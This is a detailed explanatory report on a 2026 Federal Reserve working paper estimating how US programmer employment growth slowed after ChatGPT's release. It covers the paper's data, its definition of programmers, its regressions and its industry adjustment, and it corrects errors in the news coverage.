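# The Federal Reserve study of US programmer employment since ChatGPT

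## The study, its data and its definition of a programmer

*AI and Coder Employment: Compiling the Evidence* (2026) is a working paper by Leland Crane and Paul Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, which governs the US central bank. It examines employment in programming-heavy US occupations before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text and computer code and can then write both. Programmers took up such models early, and Crane and Soto wanted to know whether this had begun to show in programmer employment. They conclude, with qualifications, that it had. Programmer employment kept growing after ChatGPT's release, but much more slowly than before. After allowing for changes in the industries that employ programmers, they estimate the loss of growth at about 3 percentage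 points a year.

The paper, dated March 20, 2026, is number 2026-018 in the Federal Reserve Board's Finance and Economics Discussion Series, where staff economists publish preliminary work for others to criticize. Its conclusions are those of its two authors, both on the Fed's staff, and not necessarily those of other staff or the Board of Governors. News coverage followed in late April, including The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*.

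One of the two has since co-written a staff paper, released in November, on AI's effects across the economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects on the labor market so far as "small and somewhat mixed", with some effect on early-career workers and some narrow occupations. Both papers could well be right, because programmers are only about one US worker in 27, and even a marked slowdown in their employment would barely change total US employment.

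### Why the study starts with programmers

Crane and Soto reasoned that if generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images) is going to change the job market substantially, the change should appear first in coding. Their main evidence comes from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than four million conversations with Claude. They used Claude to match each user's request to the closest task on a government list of work tasks, under a procedure meant to protect privacy. Each task belongs to an occupation, so the matches show roughly which occupations' work people bring to Claude. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of the queries, compared with 3.4 percent of the US workforce, and nearly all of those queries involved programming.

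It is doubtful how far that third applies beyond Claude. Crane and Soto cite a study by Chatterji and colleagues, who found that only 4.2 percent of prompts from consumer ChatGPT accounts concerned programming. Crane and Soto suggest that people may use ChatGPT more for private purposes, whereas under a quarter of the Claude queries were unrelated to work. That can hardly explain the whole difference, because even if three quarters of all ChatGPT prompts were private and every programming prompt was for work, programming would make up only about 17 percent of work-related prompts. However, the Claude data exclude business accounts and companies that connect their own software to the model, where coders may be especially common.

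The case for starting with programmers doesn't depend on the exact share, though. Separate survey evidence from Bick and colleagues and from Bonney and colleagues also puts computer and mathematical occupations, and the information sector, at or near the top for AI use. The ranking therefore looks fairly safe, even though the size of the lead is uncertain.

Heavy use also does not necessarily mean replacement. Handa and colleagues classed 57 percent of the usage as helping a person, for example by explaining something or improving a draft over several rounds, and 43 percent as doing the task with little human involvement. A tool that makes coders faster could lead employers to want fewer or more of them, so the two economists set out to measure the effect on jobs.

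### The household survey and the payroll survey

To follow one occupation month by month, the economists needed data on what individual workers do, which they took from the Current Population Survey (CPS), called the household survey in this report. Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 eligible households a month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*. They ask people for their job title and usual duties, and analysts turn the answers into standard occupation codes.

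The other big monthly source is the Current Employment Statistics survey (CES), called the payroll survey here. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects payroll records from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies for it. The sample is far larger and the totals are more reliable, but the results are broken down only by industry and place, not by occupation.

The two surveys count workers differently. A freelance web developer who has not set up a company appears only in the household survey. A developer with two salaried jobs counts as one person in the household survey and two jobs in the payroll survey. The household survey is also noisier. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*, a monthly change in total employment must reach about 600,000 to be statistically significant in the household survey, against 136,000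 in the payroll survey. Statisticians also correct the payroll survey once a year using near-complete counts from unemployment-insurance tax records, but they have no such counts for correcting employment in the household survey. That survey gets new population estimates each January, usually without a revision of the earlier months, so the series can jump.

This matters more for a small group than for the whole workforce. If each household had one worker, 60,000 households would include about 2,200 programmers, and fewer after excluding households that don't respond. Non-response is a growing problem for both surveys. *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, listed falling response rates as a risk to data quality. Decker's *Measuring Payroll Employment* (2026) found that revisions to the payroll survey are usually small but have grown in recent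 years.

The two surveys' employment totals have also diverged since the pandemic. Between March 2023 and March 2024, total employment grew by 0.3 percent in the household survey and by 1.2 percent in the payroll survey. Uncorrected household figures would therefore understate growth in many occupations. To adjust for this, Crane and Soto multiplied each occupation's share of employment in the household survey by the payroll total. For November 2022 that means roughly 3.7 percent of 158 million jobs, or about 5.8 million programmers (the base figure in their own calculations is 5.735 million). They call the adjustment "fairly crude", a fair description because it assumes the household survey undercounted every occupation by the same proportion. Their regressions, the statistical fits that compare growth before and after ChatGPT, use 133 monthly observations, from January 2015 to January 2026.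 No household data exist for October 2025, so they estimated that month from the September and November figures.

### Occupations, industries and rates of growth

An occupation is the kind of work a person does, and an industry is the kind of business their employer is in. A software developer at a bank works in the banking industry, as do the bank's tellers and loan officers. The household survey records both occupation and industry for every worker. The study uses both throughout, because programmer jobs can disappear when a bank shrinks or when it stays the same size but employs fewer programmers.

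The results also mix levels with growth rates. A level is a number of jobs, such as the roughly 5.7 million that programmers held in November 2022. A growth rate is the percentage by which the level changes in a year. If an occupation has 100,000 workers and its growth drops from 5 percent a year to 2 percent, the growth rate has fallen by 3 percentage points, but the level still rises, to 102,000 instead of 105,000. The occupation has 3,000 fewer jobs than it would have had at the old rate, possibly without anyone losing a job.

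With the adjustment for industries, the growth rate of programmer employment dropped by about 3 percentage points, but the number of programmers kept rising. The Decoder wrongly reported that employment, after this adjustment, "is still falling by about three percentage points a year".

### Which occupations count as programming

No official category matches the set of workers the economists wanted to study. The government's group of computer and mathematical occupations (the source of the 3.4 percent above) includes project managers and computer support staff, who may write little code, and leaves out people who program machine tools. Crane and Soto therefore built their own group from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that describes the tasks and skills of about 1,000 occupations.

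The study starts with a score from 1 to 5 for how important computer programming skill is to an occupation. These scores come largely from trained job analysts. O*NET has eight of them rate each occupation on 35 skills. About 900 occupations had a programming score. For most of the rest, which were catch-all categories such as "machinists, all other", the economists averaged the scores of neighboring occupations. For about 40 more, they used a statistical model, trained on the scored occupations, to estimate the score from the written list of tasks. On occupations with known scores, the model's ranking was close to the real one (a rank correlation of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement).

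They then applied the scores to the household survey, which uses broader occupation codes. When a survey category covers several O*NET occupations, it gets an average of their scores. This can change a score a lot. Web developers score 4.12 on their own, but the survey category that combines them with computer scientists includes jobs where coding matters less, so it scores 2.78.

Last came the cut-off, which the economists set at 2.76. The table gives every occupation above it and, for comparison, three that fall below.

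| Occupation in the household survey | Programming score | Share of US employment, 2022 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers (narrow occupation) | 4.75 | 0.29 |
| Software developers | 3.99 | 1.37 |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 3.62 | 0.14 |
| Database administrators | 3.47 | 0.09 |
| Computer control programmers and operators | 3.12 | 0.05 |
| Statistical assistants | 3.00 | 0.01 |
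| Physical scientists not classified elsewhere | 2.88 | 0.28 |
| Mathematical occupations not classified elsewhere | 2.85 | 0.23 |
| Astronomers and physicists | 2.82 | 0.02 |
| Computer scientists and web developers | 2.78 | 1.24 |
| **All programmers (score above 2.76)** | | **3.70** |
| Below the cut-off: computer and information systems managers | 2.75 | 0.48 |
| Below the cut-off: operations research analysts | 2.62 | 0.09 |
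| Below the cut-off: mechanical engineers | 2.54 | 0.26 |

Software developers make up 37 percent of the group, and computer scientists and web developers another third. Computer programmers are only about 8 percent, so we can infer little about the 3.7 percent as a whole from the decline of that one occupation. About one in seven of these "programmers" is a physicist, another physical scientist or a mathematician of some kind.

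Crane and Soto chose the cutoff of 2.76, which has no meaning of its own, to exclude managers and mechanical engineers, who struck them as less involved in coding. It falls in a gap of 0.03 points, and a third of the whole group is just above it. The choice seems sensible given the work that web developers and IT managers do, but the estimate loses statistical significance in about half of the tests with a somewhat narrower or wider group.

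### The score for software developers

The economists overrode their own method to include software developers, the largest occupation in the table. O*NET had no programming score for developers, and the model that worked from task lists gave them 2.28, a little above computer support staff and well below the cut-off. The score was low because the tasks listed for developers on O*NET's public website are mostly analyzing what users need, conferring with engineers, preparing reports and supervising other staff. The tasks for computer programmers, a narrower occupation, include writing and rewriting programs. The two lists therefore give the impression that developers plan software and leave the writing to programmers.

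Crane and Soto doubted that, so they looked at how workers describe their own jobs. The Census Bureau has published a sample of the job titles and duties that people reported in a 2018 survey, together with the occupation that analysts assigned to each. Many of the people classified as software developers wrote phrases such as "write code" or "write code for mobile apps". Others wrote "develop software", which might or might not mean coding. The economists sorted a sample of the answers by hand into programming, software development, and neither, deliberately keeping the vague answers about developing software out of the programming class. They then trained a model on the hand-sorted answers and used it to classify the whole file.

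By this strict test, 28 percent of the software developers described their work as programming, against 73 percent of people in the narrow occupation. That sounds low until one looks at everybody else. The only other occupations that scored higher were statistical assistants, web developers and a residual group of mathematicians, with 2, 6 and 11 people in the file. Computer-controlled machine operators and programmers, who are in the group on the strength of their O*NET score, came to 9 percent. The economists concluded that developers do code, and set their score to 4. (It appears as 3.99 in the table, after the conversion to survey codes.)

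The evidence for this was thin on its own. It came from 101 developers in a 2018 survey, and the people who had the hypothesis did the sorting. But O*NET data has since supported the decision. Singulariki's *Programming*, a June 2026 web page that republishes the data, gives software developers a programming score of 4.0, the same score the economists had picked. The slowdown also remains when software developers are left out, so the result doesn't depend on this decision.

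### Where programmers work

The largest employer of programmers by far is the industry officially called "computer systems design and related services". It consists largely of firms that write software and run computer systems for other companies under contract. About 45 percent of its workers are programmers.

The paper gives two figures for the share of US programmers who work in this industry. Crane and Soto put it at about 40 percent in the text, but at 32.6 percent in their table of industries. The Decoder repeated both, one in its article and the other in a picture caption. The lower figure fits the rest of the table. The industry has 2.68 percent of all US employment, and 45 percent of its workers are programmers. Those programmers are therefore 1.2 percent of all US workers, just under a third of the 3.7 percent who are programmers. The same calculation doesn't give 40 percent, at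 least with the 2022 numbers, so 32.6 percent is the safer figure to use.

On either figure, programmers most commonly work for contractors rather than famous technology companies or start-ups, which the economists found remarkable. Software publishers, the firms that sell their own programs, employ barely 1 percent of programmers. Official statistics also place contract software work outside the information sector, which analysts often use to represent "tech", so a chart of information-sector jobs misses the largest group of programmers.

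For some tests, the economists distinguish programmer-intensive industries, where more than 10 percent of workers are programmers, from all others. Twelve industries qualify, and they employ 47 percent of all programmers. This grouping doesn't separate tech from the rest of the economy. The twelve include data processing and computer manufacturing, but also drug makers, aircraft makers, the national security agencies, and a census category that combines newspapers with broadcasters and web search companies. Banking falls just below the threshold, at 9.4 percent, although it employs three times as many programmers as software publishers do.

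### Two ways to measure exposure to AI

Most research on AI and jobs ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or already helps with. Crane and Soto compared the two rankings that other economists use most. *GPTs are GPTs* (2024) ranks occupations by how much a language model could help with their work. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate this from O*NET descriptions, and checked its ratings against human ratings. The other ranking is based on actual use in the Claude conversations.

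Each ranking has an obvious weakness. The first relies on GPT-4, whose training data stopped in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so its judgments rested heavily on what the researchers told it such systems could do. The second relies on Claude data, which cover only how people use one chatbot now and can easily miss occupations that AI will soon affect or that it affects through other products. The economists suggest the first ranking may be better for identifying who will be exposed eventually, and the second for who is exposed already.

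To compare them they marked off, in each ranking, the most exposed occupations that together make up about 20 percent of employment:

| | High in the GPT-4 ranking | Lower in the GPT-4 ranking |
|---|---|---|
| High in the Claude ranking | 10.0 percent of employment | 8.8 percent |
| Lower in the Claude ranking | 9.9 percent | 71.2 percent |

About half of the workers in one ranking's top group are missing from the other's. Workers in both top groups make up 10 percent of employment, compared with the bit under 4 percent expected if the rankings were unrelated. That is still a low overlap for two measures that many studies treat as interchangeable. A researcher who looks for job losses "in the most exposed occupations" will study rather different people depending on which ranking they use.

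The GPT-4 ranking puts 99.5 percent of programmer employment in its top fifth, and the Claude ranking puts 98.2 percent there. For all other workers the shares are 18 and 17 percent. The economists acknowledge that the Claude result is partly circular, since they chose to study programmers because of the Claude data. The GPT-4 ranking is a more independent check. Both rankings rely on O*NET's job descriptions, so an error there could affect both, but only a very large error would move programmers out of the top fifth.

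### When the coding tools arrived

AI systems could write code before ChatGPT. OpenAI released Codex, a model for programming, in August 2021, and Crane and Soto date the release of GitHub Copilot to October of that year. Copilot is a coding assistant that suggests the next lines while a programmer types. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and made the technology available to people who weren't programmers, including managers.

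The models then improved quickly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) notes that the highest share of problems solved on SWE-Bench, a widely used software engineering test, rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. Coding agents, which take on a whole task, edit the files and run the tests with little help, followed in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code in February, and OpenAI released an agent, again named Codex, in May. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzes assistants and agents as two separate technologies, each with its own adoption date at each firm. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Carollo and colleagues cite measurements by the evaluation group METR that show the tasks getting longer with each new model.

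Any single starting date simplifies this history. Crane and Soto chose November 2022 as the most natural one because most managers probably first became aware then of what the tools might do for productivity. Their data end in January 2026. Claude Code and later tools were available in only the last twelve of the 39 months they count as "after ChatGPT", so the slowdown they measured mostly happened in the earlier years of chatbots and coding assistants.

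## Programmer employment growth before and after ChatGPT

In their simplest comparison, Crane and Soto found that programmer employment grew about 4.9 percent a year up to October 2022 and about 1.0 percent a year from November 2022 on. They had not yet adjusted for changes in the industries that employ programmers, so these figures don't explain the slowdown.

### The regression

One equation gives both growth rates:

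ln eₜ = α + β₁Dₜ + β₂t + β₃(Dₜ × t) + εₜ

Here eₜ is the number of programmers in month t, and ln is the natural logarithm. Dₜ is 0 through October 2022 and 1 from November 2022. Economists take logarithms because an occupation that grows by the same percentage every year then follows a straight line whose slope is its growth rate.

The slope before ChatGPT is β₂, and β₃ is the change in slope afterwards. Growth after ChatGPT is β₂ + β₃, so a β₃ of zero would mean that programmer employment kept growing at the same pace. α sets the height of the line, β₁ lets the line shift up or down at the break, and εₜ is the distance between the line and the data in a given month. Crane and Soto multiplied the logarithm by 1,200 (100 for percentages, 12 for months in a year), so the slopes are in log points per year, which are close to annual percentage growth. A slope of 4.88, for example, is 5.0 percent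 compound growth.

Both the height and the slope can change at the break, so the equation fits two separate lines, one to the 94 months from January 2015 and one to the 39 months from November 2022. A sudden drop in employment at the break therefore appears as a change in height, not as slower growth.

### Growth rates by industry and period

The table gives estimates for all industries, for programmer-intensive industries (where more than 10 percent of workers are programmers), and for the rest. The last column is the sum of the two before it, apart from rounding.

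| Industries | Months left out | Growth before, percent a year | Change (standard error) | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 4.88 | −3.88 (0.37) | 1.00 |
| All | January 2020 to June 2021 | 4.87 | −3.87 (0.41) | 1.00 |
| All | 2022 and 2023 | 4.81 | −3.34 (0.87) | 1.47 |
| Programmer-intensive | None | 6.11 | −6.25 (0.68) | −0.14 |
| Programmer-intensive | January 2020 to June 2021 | 5.98 | −6.12 (0.75) | −0.14 |
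| Programmer-intensive | 2022 and 2023 | 6.21 | −4.06 (0.81) | 2.15 |
| All others | None | 3.88 | −1.97 (0.55) | 1.91 |
| All others | January 2020 to June 2021 | 3.98 | −2.06 (0.59) | 1.91 |
| All others | 2022 and 2023 | 3.68 | −2.76 (1.11) | 0.92 |

There were 5.7 million programmers in November 2022, so the first row implies an average increase of about 230,000 programmers a year before ChatGPT and fewer than 60,000 a year since. Before ChatGPT, programmer employment grew unusually fast, while total private employment grew by only about 1.3 percent a year. Private employment has grown by about 0.8 percent a year since, so programmer employment now grows at close to the average rate.

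Programmer employment in programmer-intensive industries had been growing 6 percent a year, but it stopped growing after ChatGPT's release. In other industries, growth slowed from 3.9 to 1.9 percent a year, so the slowdown also affected programmers at banks and other employers outside the software business.

Leaving out the 18 pandemic months makes almost no difference. They all came before ChatGPT, so removing them can't affect growth after its release, and it barely changes the pre-ChatGPT line. Crane and Soto also ran a more demanding test that left out 2022 and 2023, because nobody knows exactly when AI might have begun to affect hiring. GitHub Copilot was on the market before ChatGPT, and many firms would have taken a while to react. The slowdown still appears in all three groups without those two years.

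However, this version gives a different result for the programmer-intensive industries, where programmer employment was flat over the whole period since November 2022 but grew by about 2 percent a year from January 2024. It therefore seems to have fallen, most likely during 2023, and then recovered modestly, although 25 months of data from a noisy survey can't establish this firmly. The recovery is only weak evidence against an effect of AI, because the industries themselves may have been recovering too.

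The paper's table lists 133 observations in every column, though excluding the pandemic months should leave 115 and excluding 2022 and 2023 should leave 109. The estimates differ between columns, so the economists clearly treated those months differently. They may have given each month its own dummy variable (1 in that month, 0 in all others), which removes the month's influence on the estimates but keeps it in the count. Otherwise, the count is a mistake.

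### How much slowing was to be expected

Crane and Soto also drew a straight line through the number of programmers from 2016 to 2019 and extended it to 2026. Actual employment is still fairly close to that line, even though the growth rate has dropped so far. This is partly because the line assumes the same number of added jobs every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. Even if the occupation had kept adding 230,000 jobs a year, its growth rate would have fallen to about 3.8 percent by mid-2024.

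About one point of the 3.9-point slowdown could come from assuming that employment normally grows at a constant percentage rate. The exact figure depends on how steadily employment rose before 2022, but most of the slowdown remains with or without that assumption.

### "Nearly halved" and "falling"

Programmer job growth fell by about four fifths, from 4.88 to 1.00 percent, though The Decoder reported in its headline that it had "nearly halved". The estimate that excludes 2022 and 2023 shows the mildest slowdown for all industries, but even there growth fell by more than two thirds. Among the estimates that use every month, only the one for less programmer-intensive industries, which employ about half of all programmers, fits the headline. The word "halved" doesn't appear in the paper, and the abstract describes employment as decelerating "sharply".

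The article's statement that employment is "still falling" errs in the other direction. A fall of 3 percent a year would have left about 5.2 million programmers in January 2026, whereas growth of 1 percent a year takes the number to about 5.9 million. The mistake may have come from a footnote in the paper, which applies a "3 percent annual decline" to 5.8 million programmers to estimate the size of the effect. But the main text states that the raw statistics "do not support a view that coder employment is collapsing". The newsletter AI as Normal Technology correctly described employment as still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

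### Repairs to the household survey

All these growth rates depend on scaling the household survey to payroll totals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) warns that the survey's January population updates can distort its trend, and the 2025 update was especially large. According to BLS's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2025* (2025), that update added 2.0 million employed people, largely to account for recent immigration, and the agency did not revise the official figures for earlier months.

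Before that update, the survey had shown much smaller job gains than the payroll survey. Two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the difference between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024 at 3.6 million jobs in *How Much Does Immigration Data Explain the Employment‑Gap Puzzle?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025). They tested whether undocumented immigration could explain the gap and found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship across industries.

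Raw household figures would therefore have shown slowdowns in many occupations after 2022 that did not really happen. The scaling adds about 0.9 percentage points to measured programmer growth between March 2023 and March 2024, which makes a slowdown less likely to appear.

Scaling every occupation by the same factor may even overstate programmer growth, because it could count some of the growth in jobs such as waiting tables and nursing as growth in programming. The New York Fed researchers traced the gap mainly to leisure and hospitality and to education and health services. Professional and business services, the sector that includes contract software firms, contributed little.

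An occupation's share of employment can also change without any hiring. The January 2025 update raised the estimated number of employed Asians by 5 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for all workers. Asians hold a large share of US software jobs, so the update would have raised programmers' share of employment somewhat that month. Both problems would make the slowdown look milder than it was.

The payroll totals were also uncertain when the paper came out, because statisticians had not yet checked the months after March 2025 against tax records. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) has since put the error for March 2026 at only 79,000 jobs, or 0.1 percent.

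The October 2025 figures are missing because a government shutdown suspended the household survey. Crane and Soto estimated them partly from November's data, when only 64.0 percent of households responded, the lowest rate on record according to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*. October is only one of 133 months, so the estimate can have little effect on the results.

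### Why the monthly figures are not independent

A household stays in the survey for four months, leaves for eight and returns for four more, so about three quarters of the sample carries over from one month to the next. If the sample happens to include too many programmers in March, it will probably include too many in April. A standard error calculated as if the 133 months were independent would therefore be too small.

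Crane and Soto used Newey-West standard errors, which allow for correlation between the errors of nearby months. They set the window at 16 months, long enough to cover a household's whole time in the survey and any seasonal pattern. The 95 percent range for the all-industry slowdown is about 3.2 to 4.6 points a year. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because the method tends to give standard errors that are too small in short series, and the period after ChatGPT is little more than twice the 16-month window. But the estimate is ten times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown even if the true standard error is somewhat larger.

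### Programmers' wages

After limiting the influence of extreme values, Crane and Soto saw no break in programmers' average wages in 2022. They judged this by eye and reported no regression like the one for jobs. If employers wanted fewer programmers, one would expect pay to weaken along with job growth. Crane and Soto concluded that the main effect had been on the number of programmers employed, but added that the question needs more work.

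Average pay can also hide a change in pay if the mix of workers changes. In their August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of less-exposed workers of the same age. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers. Young workers usually earn less, so the average wage rises when employers hire fewer of them, even if nobody gets a raise.

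Having fewer junior programmers raises average pay, which could conceal a small decline in programmers' pay, but hardly a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm employs 20 junior programmers at $80,000 and 80 senior ones at $140,000, an average of $128,000. With 19 percent fewer juniors, the average rises to about $129,900, or 1.5 percent. A general pay cut of 1.5 percent would cancel out this rise, but a cut of 10 percent would still lower the average noticeably. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise found in the November 2025 version of their paper that employers in exposed occupations had adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay.

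## Separating a shock to programmers from a slump in their industries

Programmer employment could have slowed because the industries that employ programmers slumped. Nearly half of all programmers work in the twelve programmer-intensive industries, and the largest of these stopped growing at about the time ChatGPT came out. Crane and Soto checked this in the payroll survey, using a similar group of industries. Employment there grew 3.8 percent a year before the pandemic and 4.7 percent a year from February 2020 to October 2022, but has since shrunk by 1.0 percent a year. At contract software firms, growth went from 3.9 percent to minus 1.3 percent. Total private employment grew slightly faster after ChatGPT's release than in the pandemic period before it, so the decline in these industries wasn't just part of a wider slowdown.

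A firm short of customers or credit usually hires fewer workers of every kind. If demand had fallen for programmers in particular, programmer employment should have grown more slowly than other employment in the same industry. The two economists therefore estimated how many programmers there would have been if both had grown at the same rate, and compared this with the actual number.

### Splitting programmer growth in two

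The calculation starts with bookkeeping. Let sᵢ be the share of all programmers who worked in industry i last month, and let gᵢ be the growth rate of programmer employment in that industry since then. The growth rate of programmer employment as a whole, g, is the average of the industry rates, weighted by those shares:

g = Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ

The sign Σᵢ means "add up over all industries". Now let kᵢ be the growth rate of employment among everyone in industry i who isn't a programmer. Adding and subtracting kᵢ inside the sum gives

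g = Σᵢ sᵢkᵢ + Σᵢ sᵢ(gᵢ − kᵢ)

The first sum, the between-industry part, is the rate at which programmer employment would have grown if programmer numbers in every industry had kept pace with those of other staff. The second sum, the within-industry part, is negative when industries come to employ fewer programmers relative to other staff. Crane and Soto use the first sum as their counterfactual and interpret the second as the occupation-specific shock. The equation requires no assumption about the economy, because the kᵢ terms always cancel.

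Suppose there are 100 programmers, 60 in industry A and 40 in industry B. Over a year, the number of other workers grows by 2 percent in A and 5 percent in B. If programmers had kept pace in each industry, their number would have grown by 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2 percent. Suppose A still has 60 programmers and B now has 41, so their number actually grew by 1 percent. The occupation-specific part is 1 − 3.2 = −2.2 percentage points. Comparing growth within each industry gives the same result, since programmers fell behind other workers by 2 points in A and 2.5 points in B, and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 2.2.

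By contrast, if a slump stopped all hiring in both industries, programmer growth and the counterfactual would both drop to zero, so the occupation-specific part would be zero too, even though programmers were having a bad year.

### Why the comparison leaves programmers out

Economists have long used splits like this one, often comparing an occupation with its whole industry. That comparison works poorly where programmers make up much of the workforce, because their own losses lower the industry total. For example, if a contract software firm with 100 workers, 45 of them programmers, cuts its programmers by 10 percent and keeps everyone else, its total employment falls by 4.5 percent. Programmer employment has then fallen only 5.5 percentage points more than the firm's total, but 10 points more than employment among the other workers.

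Crane and Soto therefore removed programmers from each industry before calculating its growth. They call this choice "conservative", even though it makes the slowdown larger (3.2 points a year, compared with about 2.2 with programmers included).

### From monthly rates to an index

The economists calculated the counterfactual growth rate for each month and chained the rates into an index. If the rate is 0.3 percent in one month and 0.1 percent in the next, an index that starts at 100 rises to 100.3 and then to about 100.4. They updated the shares sᵢ every month, so the weights reflect programmers' moves between industries. To limit noise, they merged industries that had fewer than 10 survey respondents in any month into catch-all groups within the same broad sector.

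They scaled the index to equal the actual number of programmers in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The two lines on their chart therefore have to meet at that date, and only the differences between their slopes before and after it are informative.

Finally, they ran the same regression as for raw employment, but replaced ln eₜ with ln eₜ − ln Zₜ, where Zₜ is the counterfactual number of programmers in month t. The coefficient β₂ is now the rate at which programmer employment was rising or falling relative to the counterfactual before ChatGPT, and β₃ is the change in that rate afterwards. The rough scaling of the household survey to payroll totals multiplies eₜ and Zₜ by the same factor, so it cancels out of the difference.

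### The assumption of an unchanged job mix

Interpreting the within-industry part as a shock to programmers requires assuming that it would otherwise have been zero, meaning that industries would have grown or shrunk without changing their mix of jobs. Crane and Soto argue that changes in demand, productivity, access to finance or taxes generally affect how many people an industry hires but not the mix of jobs employers want. They consider the assumption a reasonable approximation and leave a formal test to others.

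A slump can affect some of a company's occupations more than others. A software company that is short of money may cancel its next product but keep supporting its existing ones. It then needs fewer developers but about as many support and sales staff as before. The calculation would show an occupation-specific shock, even though the cause was the company's shortage of money. The opposite can happen if a company cuts its recruiters and marketing staff first and protects its engineers. Nobody has shown which was more common after 2022, and the answer is especially important for software firms.

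*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of job advertisements, uses similar reasoning. Its main analysis groups the advertisements by occupation and seniority to break down changes in the AI exposure of advertised work. Because higher interest rates may have hurt some sectors more than others, the researchers repeated the analysis within each broad sector, which removes any shock that affects all of a sector's job groups alike. The results hardly changed, and exposure within the same occupation and level of seniority still fell after 2023. This is decent evidence that shifts between sectors don't explain the results, but it doesn't test the assumption of an unchanged job mix, because a slump that hit some jobs in a sector harder than others would distort both studies.

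### The three-point estimate

The table gives the regression results in percentage points a year. The first column of figures shows how much faster or slower programmer employment grew than the counterfactual before November 2022, and the other columns show estimates of how that difference changed afterwards.

| Industries | Difference before ChatGPT | Change after (standard error) | Change, without January 2020 to June 2021 | Change, without 2022 and 2023 |
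|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.96 | −3.22 (0.64) | −3.00 | −4.43 |
| Programmer-intensive | −2.36 | −3.56 (1.07) | −3.12 | −5.94 |
| All others | +0.62 | −3.02 (0.41) | −2.98 | −3.41 |

The paper's introduction rounds the −3.22 estimate to "about 3 percent," and the news coverage rounds it to 3 percentage points. The estimate's 95 percent range is about −4.5 to −2.0 points. All nine estimates of the change are negative, statistically significant, and at least 2.98 points in size.

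Adjusting for the industry counterfactual removes only about a sixth of the raw 3.88-point slowdown in programmer growth across all industries. In programmer-intensive industries, it removes more than two fifths, reducing the slowdown from 6.25 points to 3.56. Those industries did slump, and anyone who looked only at software firms would have blamed AI for much of that slump.

In all other industries, the adjustment instead raises the slowdown from 1.97 to 3.02 points. Employment of programmers' colleagues at banks, manufacturers and similar employers apparently grew faster after 2022 than before, so programmers' growth slowed more relative to their colleagues' than it did on its own. Trouble at software firms can't easily explain this result.

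### A counterfactual that rises too fast

Programmers were already falling behind the counterfactual by about 1 point a year before ChatGPT. Taken at face value, this means that employers had been slowly shifting away from programmers for years, and that 3.2 points of the 4.2-point annual shortfall since then are new. Crane and Soto rightly count only those 3.2 points.

I doubt that the earlier lag was real, though.

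The regression results also imply that the counterfactual grew about 5.8 percent a year before ChatGPT and about 5.2 percent since. No plausible mix of American industries has grown that fast lately. In the payroll survey, private employment as a whole has grown much more slowly than that since ChatGPT, and employment in programmer-intensive industries has fallen.

The most likely explanation is sampling noise. Suppose two industries have equal weight and their workforces never change, but survey estimates of each vary between 100 and 110. One month, the first industry's estimate rises from 100 to 110 (up 10 percent) and the second's falls from 110 to 100 (down 9.1 percent), so the average growth rate is +0.45 percent. The next month the estimates swap back, and the average is again +0.45 percent. Both estimates are back where they began, but the chained index has risen by 0.9 percent. Over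 many months and many small industries, this upward drift can add up to several points a year.

Two of the paper's alternative calculations fit this explanation. When Crane and Soto merged all industries with fewer than 50 respondents, which reduces the noise, the earlier lag disappeared. When they included programmers in industry growth, the lag became a lead of 1.8 points a year. The second result is hard to explain otherwise, because including programmers should barely matter in industries where they make up less than a tenth of workers, yet it raises their earlier lead there from 0.6 to 3.1 points. If the survey happens to sample too many programmers in an industry, including them gives that industry extra weight just before its measured employment drops back, which roughly offsets the drift.

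The drift distorts the chart more than the three-point estimate, so the size of the gap between the chart's lines is best ignored. If the drift was the same before and after ChatGPT, it cancels out of the estimate, which measures a change in slope. But the drift has probably grown, because fewer households have been answering the survey and smaller samples are noisier. In that case 3.2 points is somewhat too high. The economists' estimate with programmers included, 2.2 points, is probably too low, as the example of the firm with 45 programmers shows. A figure between the two seems most likely.

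### The difference between this benchmark and a world without AI

The calculation compares programmers with their colleagues and uses no information about AI. The estimate would therefore include anything else that hit programmers across all industries after 2022. If AI changed the size of the industries themselves, that effect is already part of the benchmark. AI as Normal Technology described the benchmark as a "no-AI counterfactual", though, and the paper's own introduction comes close to the same wording.

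*Explaining Job Polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2011) illustrates the second problem with an example borrowed from the economist Paul Krugman. Every hamburger needs one bun and one patty, and a new technique halves the labor needed to make a patty. Hamburgers become cheaper and people buy more of them, so bakers hire more bun-makers even though the technique affects only patties.

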